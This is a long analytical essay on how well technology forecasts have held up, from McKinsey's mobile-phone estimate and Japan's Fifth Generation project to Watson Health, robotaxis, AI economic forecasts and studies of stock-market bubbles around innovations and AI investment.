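The McKinsey forecast is famous but too poorly documented to count in a base rate. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* dates it to 1980 and says it concerned American subscribers, which makes the realized-to-promised ratio 109 million ÷ 900,000, or about 121. But *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, in the newsletter So What?, says AT&T had asked about the whole world, and *The Economist* said the same in October 1999. The world had more than 700 million subscribers in 2000, which would make the ratio about 800. All these accounts are secondhand, and the original study doesn't seem to be public, so nobody can check what AT&T asked or what prices the consultants assumed.

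The evidence that growth surprised the industry is better. RCR Wireless reports that the United States passed a million subscribers less than four years after the first commercial service opened in October 1983. If the forecast was real, the country passed the predicted number about 13 years early. The network had more than 13 million subscribers after a decade, and its growth exceeded the hopes of "even its most ardent fans."

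When the government broke up AT&T in 1984, the regional telephone companies got its cellular business. AT&T returned to mobile phones a decade later by buying McCaw Cellular for more than $11 billion. The usual explanation, that bad advice kept AT&T out of the business, is therefore too simple.

Other forecasts for mobile phones were much too high. Iridium spent about $5 billion on a satellite network for phones that would work anywhere on Earth. It attracted a small fraction of the customers it needed and filed for bankruptcy in 1999, less than a year after starting service.

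### Mass production and one-off projects

Flyvbjerg and others have suggested that technologies made of small, repeated units tend to do better than large one-off projects. One possible reason is Wright's law, which holds that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If that percentage is 20, the tenth reactor of a design costs 48 percent as much as the first, while the millionth solar panel costs about 1 percent as much as the first. Manufacturers can also test a change within weeks, while the builders of a machine like ITER may wait decades to learn whether a choice was right.

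According to Grist, Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues tested part of this idea on 401 electricity projects in 57 countries. More than three-quarters of the projects cost more than planned, and the average overrun was 66 percent. Hydroelectric dams averaged 1,865 megawatts and nuclear plants 987, while wind and solar farms averaged under 40. The smaller types had fewer and smaller overruns, even per megawatt. Solar farm builders were also lucky because panel prices fell during construction, and projects that took longer cost less.

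Larger dams had worse overruns, nuclear plants had them at any size, and larger wind and solar farms had fewer. The wind and solar result contradicts a simple rule that small projects are better, but repetition could explain it, since a larger solar farm contains more identical panels. Nuclear overruns are harder to explain by size alone, because they became slightly more common over time.

Wind power fits this pattern only partly. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that turbine costs fell about 4 percent a year while onshore installation costs didn't fall, perhaps because manufacturers kept making turbines larger and harder to install. They expect wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour and solar to fall to about $8 by 2050. Offshore turbines are larger still, yet *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* (2021) reports that forecasters underestimated their cost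 reductions in the 2010s and overestimated nuclear power's. Ordinary roads are one-off projects too, and in Flyvbjerg and Bester's data their traffic was on average within a few percent of forecasts.

Repeated production at best explains why a technology becomes cheap to make, not whether people will want it or what it will do for them. Motorola used an assembly line to build Iridium's satellites in days instead of months, but Iridium still ran out of money. The cost of DNA sequencing fell even faster than that of solar power, but most of the cures that politicians and scientists had predicted did not follow.

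## Earlier forecasts about AI itself

The closest comparison for today's AI forecasts is earlier ones. Governments and companies have made them for decades, so many of the predicted dates have passed. Japan's Fifth Generation project was supposed to produce computers that could think and talk, but it ended in 1992 with machines that hardly anyone wanted. IBM spent at least $3.6 billion buying companies for its Watson Health unit, then sold much of the unit for a little over $1 billion. Robotaxis work, but they arrived years after their makers' deadlines. Forecasters have also underestimated AI. In 2022, people with excellent forecasting records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did.

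### The Fifth Generation and expert systems

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1982. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), the aim was a machine that could think, talk and respond to voice commands. Japan's leading computer companies would pool their resources in a multibillion-dollar effort to overtake the United States.

The engineers planned to run many processors at once and to program them in logic. In a logic language such as Prolog, a programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Given a list of everyone's parents and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can find all the grandparents without step-by-step instructions.

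After seven years, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project showed American scientists a working computer. It impressed them but did less to extend the limits of AI than they had expected. The ministry later gave the software away but still found few users. The Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* puts the cost at $400 million over ten years and calls the result a disastrous failure. In a New York Times story reproduced by San José State University, the project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, acknowledged criticism that "we have failed to achieve such grand goals."

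Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who evaluated the project in its last year, recalled that it was also meant to show that Japan could do original research instead of exploiting foreign knowledge. It did better at this than at sales, producing important work on running logic programs on many processors. But ordinary microprocessors had improved so quickly that customers had little reason to buy a special computer for AI.

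Fear of the Japanese project helped persuade the American government to start its own, the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent $1 billion from 1983 to 1993. One of its goals was a military vehicle that could drive itself.

Meanwhile, companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from specialists. The best known, XCON, checked orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers and saved the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. By a common textbook estimate, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. But XCON needed constant upkeep, and its maintainers reported in 1987 that about half of its 6,200 rules changed every year. The same year, the market for Lisp machines, specialized computers for AI programs, collapsed as cheaper general-purpose computers caught up. Symbolics, the leading manufacturer, filed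 for bankruptcy in 1993. Digital's savings from XCON did little for investors in the companies selling AI hardware.

### Watson Health

In 2011 IBM's Watson computer beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and IBM set out to apply the technology to medicine. It launched Watson Health in April 2015 and within a year bought four health companies: Phytel, Explorys, the medical imaging software maker Merge Healthcare ($1 billion) and the health data seller Truven Health Analytics ($2.6 billion). In Fortune's *IBM is buying Truven to boost its Watson Health unit* (2016), the unit's general manager, Deborah DiSanzo, says the Truven purchase will make IBM the world's leading health data and analytics company. John Kelly, then a senior IBM executive, called the whole initiative a "bet the ranch" move, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in ChannelE2E's *IBM Sells Portion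 of Watson Health Business to Francisco Partners* (2022).

The medical results were poor. MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Houston, spent $62 million on a Watson system to advise on treatment and shelved it before doctors used it with patients. In 2019 IBM stopped developing its Watson tools for drug discovery because they sold badly, according to DOTmed's *IBM has sold the data and analytics business of Watson Health*. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of the unit to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm. The companies didn't disclose the price, but AuntMinnie's *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm* cites a Bloomberg report that it was more than $1 billion.

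Dividing $1 billion by the $3.6 billion that IBM paid for Merge and Truven gives 0.28. This is only a rough guide to what IBM's shareholders earned, because IBM kept part of the unit and received its revenue for six years, but had also paid for Phytel, Explorys and developing Watson.

Judged by revenue, the unit would have looked like a success. Dan Olds, an analyst at Intersect360 Research, told EnterpriseAI (2022) that Watson Health had passed $1 billion in revenue, partly because of the companies it had bought. Truven alone came with more than 8,500 clients. A company can therefore report large "AI revenue" by buying businesses that already have customers, much as analysts reached a trillion dollars for nanotechnology by counting whole cars. MarketScan and Micromedex, two of the main databases in the 2022 sale, had come with Truven, so the buyers may also have been paying mostly for these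 older products.

### Self-driving cars

Car and technology companies gave dates for self-driving cars, which makes their promises easy to check.

| Year | Forecaster | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people will be able to ride within five years | Public driverless service near Phoenix from October 2020 |
| 2016 | Ford | Large numbers of driverless cars for ride-hailing in 2021 | Ford shut down Argo AI, its self-driving venture, in 2022 |
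| 2017 | General Motors | Robotaxis at large scale in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened to the public on a small scale in 2022, and GM stopped funding it in 2024 |
| 2018 | Waymo | Up to 20,000 Jaguars by about 2022, enough for a million trips a day | Roughly 90,000 to 130,000 trips a day in September 2026 |
| 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | First paid rides in June 2025, with an employee in the car |

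Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, is now the largest American robotaxi service. In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The company admitted riders gradually at first. From October 14, anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a car (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*).

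The company doesn't publish the size of its fleet in each city, but Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, passes on estimates from Bloomberg. They add up to at least 3,600 cars, of which more than 1,200 are in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. State data in Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, show 1.53 million driverless rides in California that September, or about 51,000 a day. That is about 24 rides per car per day. If cars in other states are as busy, the national total is

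3,600 × 24 ≈ 86,000 rides a day

The 4 million trips a month in Herger's title would be about 130,000 a day. Four years after the due date, the realized-to-promised ratio is around 0.1, measured against the million daily trips promised in 2018. The fleet is about a fifth of the planned 20,000 cars, and each car makes about half the 50 trips a day that the plan implied.

Hubbard also points out that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger, so the company has to run a car for almost two miles for every mile it can charge for. Human taxi drivers cover many empty miles too.

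Part of the reason for the missed dates is that a car can drive well in demonstrations long before anyone can show that it is safe. In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, calculated how much test driving such proof would take. If a car has *r* fatal accidents per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without one is e^(−rn). To be 95 percent confident that a car with no fatal accidents is at least as safe as a human driver, *n* has to be large enough to bring that chance down to 5 percent at the human rate. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so

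n = 3.0 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years. Less serious accidents are more common, so testers can measure their rate sooner, but engineers still have to handle many situations that a car encounters only once in millions of miles.

GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion on Argo AI. In October 2022 Bloomberg cited a McKinsey estimate that the whole industry had spent about $100 billion, in an article arguing that self-driving cars were going nowhere. That forecast was bad too, as Waymo went from about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to some 600,000 by September 2026, using the lower estimate above. As with railways, a technology can succeed after many of its early backers have lost money.

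All three programs are famous, the first two for disappointing people, so they can't show how often AI forecasts fail.

### What McKinsey expected by 2025

The best-known economic forecasts put a dollar value on AI or its uses in a given year. They count different things:

| Forecast | What the number measures | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey 2013, knowledge work | Potential yearly economic impact in 2025 | $5.2 to $6.7 trillion |
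| McKinsey 2013, autonomous vehicles | Potential yearly economic impact in 2025 | $0.2 to $1.9 trillion |
| PwC 2017 | World output in 2030 above a baseline | Up to $15.7 trillion |
| McKinsey 2018 | Extra world output by 2030 | About $13 trillion |

McKinsey's 2013 report *Disruptive technologies* estimated the potential economic impact of 12 technologies. This impact included benefits that customers don't pay for, so it was neither GDP nor revenue, and it depended on how many people adopted the technology. In a later article, the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, wrote that the combined impact "will reach" $14 trillion to $33 trillion by 2025, where the original report had used "could." The institute also warned about hype in that article, citing the more than 1,500 online exchanges for business trade founded in the late 1990s, most of which disappeared.

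McKinsey estimated that by 2025 software could do as much knowledge work as 110 million to 140 million full-time workers. The dollar amounts work out to about $47,000 a worker. McKinsey described computers that could follow loosely worded instructions and make subtle judgments, which is a fair description of the chatbots of 2025.

No statistical agency counts the work that software takes over, so nobody can calculate a ratio for the dollar value, but customers' spending gives some idea of it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025. If all sellers of such tools had five times that revenue, or $65 billion, users would have had to gain $80 for every dollar they spent to reach $5.2 trillion. The true multiple could be lower, because some users pay nothing and older software also automates office work. Still, $5.2 trillion is more than 4 percent of world output,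 and a gain that large should be easy to notice. The ratio was probably well below 1.

The forecast for vehicles was clearly too high. McKinsey included cars that drive themselves only some of the time, and counted the value of fewer accidents, lower fuel use and drivers' freed time. But in 2025 the driver of almost any private car still had to watch the road, so drivers gained little free time. Robotaxis added very little. Even at 600,000 rides a week and an assumed $20 a ride, Waymo would take in about $620 million a year, or 0.3 percent of McKinsey's low estimate. Chinese robotaxi companies would have to take in hundreds of times as much as Waymo to make up the difference.

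### Forecasts of world output in 2030

PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018) explains the method behind the firm's $15.7 trillion estimate. World output was about $75 trillion in 2016, and PwC expected it to reach $114 trillion in 2030 if past trends continued. New uses of AI would raise the 2030 figure by up to 14 percent, which would lift annual growth from about 3 percent to about 4. PwC's *AI to drive GDP gains of $15.7 trillion with productivity improvements* (2017), the press release for the first version, left out the "up to" and said output "will be 14% higher."

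In principle the ratio in 2030 will be

(actual output − output without the new AI) ÷ $15.7 trillion

Nobody will ever observe what world output would have been without AI. Even an estimate accurate to within 5 percent, which would be impressive for a period that includes a pandemic, could be off by $5.7 trillion, more than a third of the forecast gain. World output has grown by somewhat less than 3 percent a year since 2016, below even the baseline. That doesn't refute the forecast, because PwC assumed that everything else would go as expected and warned that its results might not show up in growth figures. World output did pass $114 trillion in 2025, five years early, but only in current dollars, which include inflation, so that doesn't show the forecast was too low.

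The forecast includes three less favorable scenarios. In the worst, the world takes until 2040 to reach the level of AI use originally expected in 2030, and the gain in 2030 is $11.2 trillion, or 71 percent of the main estimate. Delaying adoption within the period gives $14.2 trillion, and reducing the value of better products gives $15.2 trillion. None of the scenarios lowers the expected increase in a worker's output from AI, which is the main assumption a skeptic would want to change.

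More than half of the forecast gain in 2030, $9.1 trillion, comes from consumers buying products that AI has made better, more personal or quicker to use. PwC had its experts score products on these qualities, then converted the scores into inputs for an economic model. PwC called the conversion for product quality the most challenging because there was little research to rely on. A large part of the total therefore rests on expert judgment.

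McKinsey's 2018 *Notes from the AI frontier* forecast that AI would add about 1.2 percentage points a year to growth and make world output some 16 percent higher by 2030. This gives PwC's forecast less independent support than their similar totals suggest, because the 16 percent is relative to output in 2018. Against PwC's baseline for 2030, McKinsey's $13 trillion is about 11 percent. McKinsey also expected the effect on growth to be at least three times as large by 2030 as in the first five years, so slow growth in the early 2020s isn't evidence against the forecast.

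McKinsey assumed that about 70 percent of companies would use at least one type of AI by 2030. In its own 2025 survey, 88 percent of respondents said their organizations already did. The U.S. Census Bureau, which surveys a representative sample of American businesses, most of them small, found that fewer than 20 percent were using AI at the end of that year. Depending on which companies are counted and what counts as use, adoption either passed the forecast level five years early or remains far below it.

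### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts of what AI would be able to do have some of the clearest outcomes, because they often concern a test with a score. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions about AI, climate technology and other subjects. Some were experts, and others were "superforecasters," people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of its 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

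| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

At the Olympiad, the world's leading mathematics contest for high school students, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems. Both the superforecasters and the experts had thought such a result very unlikely, though the experts were less surprised.

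These four results are not independent, since the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. The same groups were much too optimistic about climate technology, so the results don't show that the forecasters were pessimists by nature. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million, about 3% of the superforecasters' forecast and 2% of the experts'. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

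The makers of self-driving cars, by contrast, were far too optimistic about what AI could do. Forecasts may have missed in different directions because some tasks allow more mistakes than others. Solving five problems out of six was enough for a gold medal, but a car that handled only five intersections out of six could not carry passengers. A test also comes with clear questions, while a company usually has to reorganize the work before it can automate a job, as factory owners did with electric motors. AI can therefore pass a test years earlier than expected while revenue for the same period falls short of the forecast.

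So far, most forecasts about money have come from consultants, and most about AI's abilities have come from tournament forecasters. That will change in 2030, the year PwC and McKinsey chose for their forecasts, when the Forecasting Research Institute scores questions on the share of American output that comes from software and information services, and on how many people in rich countries are in the labor force.

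## What the cases and larger samples show together

Seven of the ten forecasts in the table below had failed by the date their makers gave. The Human Genome Project delivered the complete sequence it promised, solar power has already far exceeded a projection for 2035, and whether the nanotechnology forecast came true depends on what counts as a sale. These cases are famous, so seven in ten is not a base rate. Larger samples provide better base rates, though mostly for share prices. One study found bubbles around 37 of 51 major innovations. Another found that 21 of 40 steep rises in the share prices of American industries were followed by a crash.

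### Ten forecasts compared

| Forecast and measure | Due | Outcome when due | Later outcome | Investors | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways of the 1840s: profit of 7% on capital | Soon after opening | At most 4.5% in 1850 | Industry revenue rose sevenfold from 1852 to 1905 | Heavy losses for those who bought near the peak | Large gain (about 8% of output in 1890, by an American estimate) |
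| US internet traffic: doubling every 100 days | 2000 | 0.4% of the implied traffic | Demand grew, but much of the fiber stayed dark | Telecom shareholders lost over $1 trillion | Cheap bandwidth |
| US online retail: $184 billion a year | 2004 | $76 billion | Passed $184 billion around 2011 | Heavy losses after March 2000 | A new way to shop |
| Human genome: full sequence for $3 billion | 2005 | Finished in 2003 at about that cost | Genomes for $200 or less | Celera sold for less than its parent had invested | Free data, faster research |
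| Genomic medicine: complete transformation of drug treatment | 2015 to 2020 | Major advances for some cancers and rare diseases | First gene-editing treatment in 2023 | Biotech's combined profits near zero by 2006 | Better care for some patients |
| Nanotechnology: market of $1 trillion a year | 2015 | $34 billion or over $1 trillion | Still in dispute | Average return unknown | No accepted estimate |
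| Fusion: American demonstration plant | About 2000 | None | None by late 2026 | Gains on paper for some | Research, but no electricity |
| Solar power: just over 600 GW worldwide | 2035 | Not yet due | 2,900 GW by 2025 | Many manufacturers failed or earned little | Much cheaper panels |
| Fifth Generation: computers that think and talk | 1992 | Machines with few users | Free software, still with few users | Mostly public money | Research on parallel computing |
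| Waymo: up to a million trips a day | About 2022 | A tiny fraction | About a tenth in September 2026 | Ford and GM gave up on rival programs | Service in 14 cities |

Late arrival is the most common pattern. Online spending reached the forecast amount seven years late, and Waymo is still far below its target four years after the due date. In both cases the forecasters understood what people would want but not how long companies would take to provide it. Fusion would also fit this pattern if it eventually succeeds.

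Backers also changed the measure of success, or left it undefined until they knew the result. The National Science Foundation never defined the nanotechnology market, so it could declare success using a count that included whole cars. Helion dropped the word "net" from its goal of net electricity.

Users often gained more than investors did, as when the prices of bandwidth, solar panels and DNA sequencing fell. The economist Paul Krugman expects the same for AI. In *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (2026), he argues that investors have valued the hyperscalers as future Microsofts, but that cheap open-weight models from China could turn them into future WorldComs.

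There are exceptions to each pattern. Fusion has supplied no electricity to users, and railway investors of the 1830s earned decent dividends. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh added up measured trends and projected a decade of American productivity growth almost exactly. The leaders of the genome project finished the sequence early, but the medical advances they predicted did not arrive on time, probably because they already knew how to sequence DNA but not how to cure common diseases.

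### How often innovations come with bubbles

People misremember even the dot-com crash. About half of the companies survived, strategy+business reported, though most people assume that nearly all of them died. Of nearly 2,000 online marketplaces for business trade, 55 percent were still active at least two years after the Nasdaq hit its low in September 2002. In a random sample of companies that sought venture capital in 1999, 48 percent lasted five years. Researchers drew these samples without knowing which companies had failed. A surviving company may still have lost its investors' money.

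In *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, Sorescu and colleagues (2018) tested for bubbles in the shares of companies that introduced 51 major innovations between 1825 and 2000. They found bubbles for 37 of the innovations, or 73 percent. The bubbles were larger for innovations that were more radical, more visible to the public, or more useful to other industries, as smartphones were to app makers.

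A sample of 51 leaves a good deal of uncertainty. The standard error of the share is

√(0.725 × 0.275 ÷ 51) ≈ 0.063

so a 95 percent range runs about 12 points either way, from 60 to 85 percent. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 59 to 83 percent. This range covers only the luck of the draw. It doesn't cover mistakes in identifying bubbles, and Sorescu and colleagues defined a bubble as a rapid rise in price followed by a decline. That is a looser standard than a price beyond anything later earnings could justify.

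The sample also leaves out technologies that never became major innovations, so it can show how often successful technologies had bubbles, but not how often technologies with bubbles succeed. If 50 of 200 new technologies became important, and 73 percent of those 50 and 40 percent of the other 150 had bubbles, about 97 technologies would have had bubbles. Only 37 of those 97, or 38 percent, would have become important. The 40 percent is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure.

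The closest evidence concerns attention rather than share prices. The consultancy Gartner popularized the "hype cycle", in which a technology passes from inflated expectations through disillusionment to widespread use. In August 2024 *The Economist* estimated that only about a fifth of technologies complete the cycle, and that roughly six in ten of those that fall into disillusionment never recover. The internet is among the minority that did, so its recovery alone is a poor reason to expect AI to recover from a crash.

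Sorescu and colleagues also found that innovating companies' shares beat the market between the start and the end of the bubble. Many investors could still have lost heavily. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes*, the Nasdaq stood at 1,005 on the day the browser company Netscape went public in August 1995, 5,132 at its peak in March 2000 and 1,185 in September 2002. Someone who bought the index on the first date and held it until the last would have gained 18 percent, while someone who bought at the peak would have lost 77 percent.

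Investors also put in more money near the peak. Companies in the sample typically sold new shares during the bubble, and sold more of them in bigger bubbles. Suppose a company has 100 shares that investors bought at $1 each. The price climbs to $3, the company sells another 100 shares, and the price falls back to $1.50. The original shares have gained 50 percent, but investors as a group have put in $400 and own shares worth $300. The bubble gave the company cheap capital. *A study of 175 years of stock market activity reveals innovation* (2018), a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, therefore advises innovating companies to view such bubbles positively.

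### Four conditions for a bubble

Some important technologies never attracted speculators. Insulin saved the lives of diabetic children without any boom in shares. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America, by contrast, rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. Goldfarb and Kirsch studied 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, including many with no bubble, and identified four factors that make a bubble more likely.

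The first factor is uncertainty about who will profit. In the early 1920s nobody knew whether radio's profits would come from selling sets, making transmitters or running stations, so investors could find a reason to buy almost any of these companies. With the telephone, by contrast, investors could tell from Bell's patent which company would profit. The second factor is the availability of shares in "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend on one technology. The third is a persuasive story, often one that includes a dramatic event. After Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight across the Atlantic, 127 airline and aircraft companies sold shares to the public. The fourth is the presence of novice investors who believe the story.

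Electric lighting comes close to an experiment because investors in Cleveland and London financed the same technology under different market conditions, although the cities differed in other ways too. Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland with arc lamps in 1879, and a London company formed to sell the same system in Britain. In Cleveland, wealthy local businessmen owned most of the shares and rarely traded them. The London exchange listed small companies and gave buyers up to two weeks to pay. Electrical companies registered in Britain in the first five months of 1882 had authorized capital of £9 million, and in May shares in the Brush company lost £600,000 in value in three days of trading. Cleveland had no comparable boom.

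Goldfarb and Kirsch reserve the word "bubble" for a boom and bust that involves either an influx of novices or particularly foolish arguments for buying. Novices and stories are also two of their four causes of bubbles, so finding them in every bubble would prove nothing. The four causes explain more if the question is why prices rose and fell at all. In later chapters, they apply the finished framework to 30 more recent technologies, which is a fairer test than the sample that suggested it. They also discuss technologies that should have had bubbles according to their theory but didn't.

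AI clearly meets at least three of the conditions. Uncertainty about who will profit is the basis of Krugman's argument, and there are many stories about AI. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is close to a pure play. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that data centers brought in $75.2 billion of Nvidia's $81.6 billion of revenue in one quarter, or 92 percent. The role of novices is less clear. In May 2026 some of the most highly valued AI developers were still private companies, so the general public could not easily buy their shares. Bell's early telephone companies also placed their shares privately, and in 1879 one of them had only 338 owners.

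### What follows a steep rise in share prices

In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) studied what happens after an industry's shares rise sharply, as AI shares have. They were responding to a challenge from Eugene Fama, a Nobel-winning economist who doubts that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts. They searched American share prices for industries that had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by 100 percentage points, and found 40 such rises from 1928 to 2012. They defined a crash as a fall of 40 percent or more from any point within the next two years.

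| Steep rises | Number | Average return after one year | Average return after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, crash | 21 | −5% | −42% |
| United States, no crash | 19 | +21% | +46% |
| United States, all | 40 | +7% | 0% |
| 31 other countries, crash | 53 | −23% | −38% |
| 31 other countries, no crash | 54 | +24% | +51% |
| 31 other countries, all | 107 | +1% | +7% |

Fama was right about average returns. The gains in the industries that kept rising canceled the losses in the ones that crashed:

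(21 × −42% + 19 × 46%) ÷ 40 ≈ 0%

But the risk of a crash after these rises was 53 percent, against 14 percent for an industry in a randomly chosen two-year period, according to Advisor Perspectives (2017). The risk also grew with the size of the rise, from 20 percent for industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points to 80 percent for those that had beaten it by 150.

Even a correct warning was hard to profit from. In the American cases that ended in a crash, prices kept rising for about six months after the industry met the criteria, gaining an average of 30 percent. Health care shares doubled between 1976 and 1978, then rose by more than 65 percent a year for another three years.

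After a rise in share prices, crashes were more likely when prices had become more volatile, the rise had accelerated, companies had issued many new shares, and young companies had outperformed old ones. Fast sales growth did not make a crash less likely in American industries, so revenue growth alone is a weak defense of AI share prices.

The 21 American crashes provide fewer than 21 independent observations because they fall into about eight periods, with four industries from 1928 and 1929 and five from 1999 and 2000. Many of them, including those in tobacco, restaurants, coal and real estate, have little to do with new technology. The cases from other countries also overlap, since the dot-com boom alone appears in ten of them.

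By this definition, a crash is far worse than an ordinary bad month. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months as data centre backlash* that in early November 2026 the Nasdaq entered a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10 percent. Later that month Krugman wrote that the fall in AI shares was still smaller than the dot-com bust but roughly comparable to the first stage of that bust, after which prices steadied for a while and then fell further.

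### How a sound market can resemble a bubble

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, describe how rational investors could produce a rise and fall in prices, so the pattern doesn't prove that investors were foolish. In their account, a technology's risks become harder to offset as it spreads, so investors demand a higher return and pay less for the same earnings. Campbell and Turner tested this mechanism on the Railway Mania.

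For example, good news might raise a company's expected earnings from $2 to $10 a share. If investors want a 5 percent return while the technology is small, the share is worth $10 ÷ 0.05 = $200. If they would want 10 percent once the whole economy had adopted it, the share would then be worth $100. Suppose they put the chance of wide adoption at 10 percent. Ignoring the time until they find out, they will pay

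0.9 × $200 + 0.1 × $100 = $190

The price has risen from about $40 to $190. In nine cases out of ten it rises further to $200, and in the tenth the economy adopts the technology and the price falls to $100. Historians of technological revolutions study only the cases where the technology was adopted, so they see a boom and a bust every time, even though $190 was a fair price because it was the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their odds.

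Pástor and Veronesi found support for this theory in American data on railroads from 1830 to 1861 and on the internet from 1992 to 2005. Campbell and Turner had found little support for it in their British data. The theory also implies that nobody can predict the fall, which is hard to reconcile with the warning signs that Greenwood and colleagues identified. Even if pricing was rational, the railways earned less than their promoters had forecast to Parliament.

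Statistical tests have trouble telling the two situations apart. Central banks use a test known as PSY, after the economists Phillips, Shi and Yu, which looks for periods when prices grow explosively instead of moving unpredictably. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, show that a new technology can produce such growth with no bubble at all. In their model, it raises the logarithm of the share price, relative to current dividends, by

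T = δ₁ + ρδ₂ + ρ²δ₃ + …

where δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the extra dividend growth that the technology will bring in each future year, and ρ is a discount factor of about 0.97. If it will add 10 percentage points in a single year ten years from now, T is 10 × 0.97⁹ ≈ 7.6 points today and 7.8 points next year. T keeps growing by about 3 percent a year as the payoff approaches. The bubble component in the same model also grows by 3 percent a year, because investors would not hold an overpriced asset unless they expected it to earn the usual return.

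Chen and colleagues then simulated share prices that contained a technology boom but no bubble. A test with a nominal error rate of 5 percent should have raised a false alarm in 5 percent of the simulations. It raised one in 93 percent when applied to prices with the trend removed, and in 100 percent when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends. Sorescu and colleagues also relied on statistical tests, and if those had a similar weakness, their count of 37 out of 51 is too high.

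To correct for this, Chen and colleagues estimated how much of a price rise could be explained by productivity, spending on information technology and patents, and tested only the remainder. For the dot-com era, this removed a brief alarm in May 1996 but left one from December 1999 to March 2000. For the AI rally of 2020 to 2025, no alarm remained for the index, but some remained for shares in Tesla and Apple.

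High share prices encourage companies to buy more computers and file more patents, so the correction treats part of the bubble as if it were technology. An alarm that survives the correction is therefore convincing. The absence of an alarm for AI is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the spending can account for the prices, not that the spending was justified. The relationship between prices and technology also changed over time in both periods, which makes the correction less reliable.

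A very different method points the other way. *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a study in which economists at Cambridge and London Business School used language models to search about 796,000 articles from 170 years of *The Economist* and score the roughly 468,000 that discussed financial markets in any depth. They put the probability of an AI bubble at 97 percent in September 2026, based on the intensity of the warnings, compared with 94 percent before the dot-com crash. The economists acknowledge that journalists constantly warn of bubbles that never come, so they compare the warnings with their usual level. Still, 97 percent seems far too precise, because there were few great bubbles in those 170 years with which to calibrate the index.

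Wang and Chen think the big chip and cloud companies have enough revenue and profit to support much of their value, and see more danger in private AI developers, thinly profitable applications and speculative data centers. That seems sensible, though a crash in one group could spread to the others, because many of these companies are one another's customers.

### Whether bubbles help the public

If investors lose and users gain, a bubble might be good for the country as a whole. *Economic Bubbles Can Be Constructive* (Bernstein, Kovvali and Zhang, 2026) separates constructive bubbles from destructive ones and argues that some may aid long-term growth. The economist Randall Morck suggests this is because economies chronically underinvest in innovation, so a mania for a new technology may bring spending closer to what would serve the public, even though the investors lose. American railroads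 fit this argument, since they kept only a small part of the gains they created.

After the crash of 1882, gas companies helped to win a law that slowed the spread of electric light, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch. London still lacked widespread electric lighting well into the 1890s, when New York and Paris already had it, and British companies missed years of experience with the technology.

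## What AI investment now requires, and what AI has delivered so far

The companies that build AI data centers now spend more, relative to the American economy, than telecom companies did at the height of the dot-com boom. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle raised their combined capital expenditure from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and they plan to spend about $800 billion in 2026. By one estimate, the American AI capacity completed by 2032 will need about $3.55 trillion in annual revenue to earn a 10 percent return. A rough count from the first half of 2026 put current AI revenue at $50 billion to $150 billion. In experiments, AI has made many kinds of work faster, but 89 percent of executives in a large survey reported no effect on their companies' productivity.

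### Spending so far

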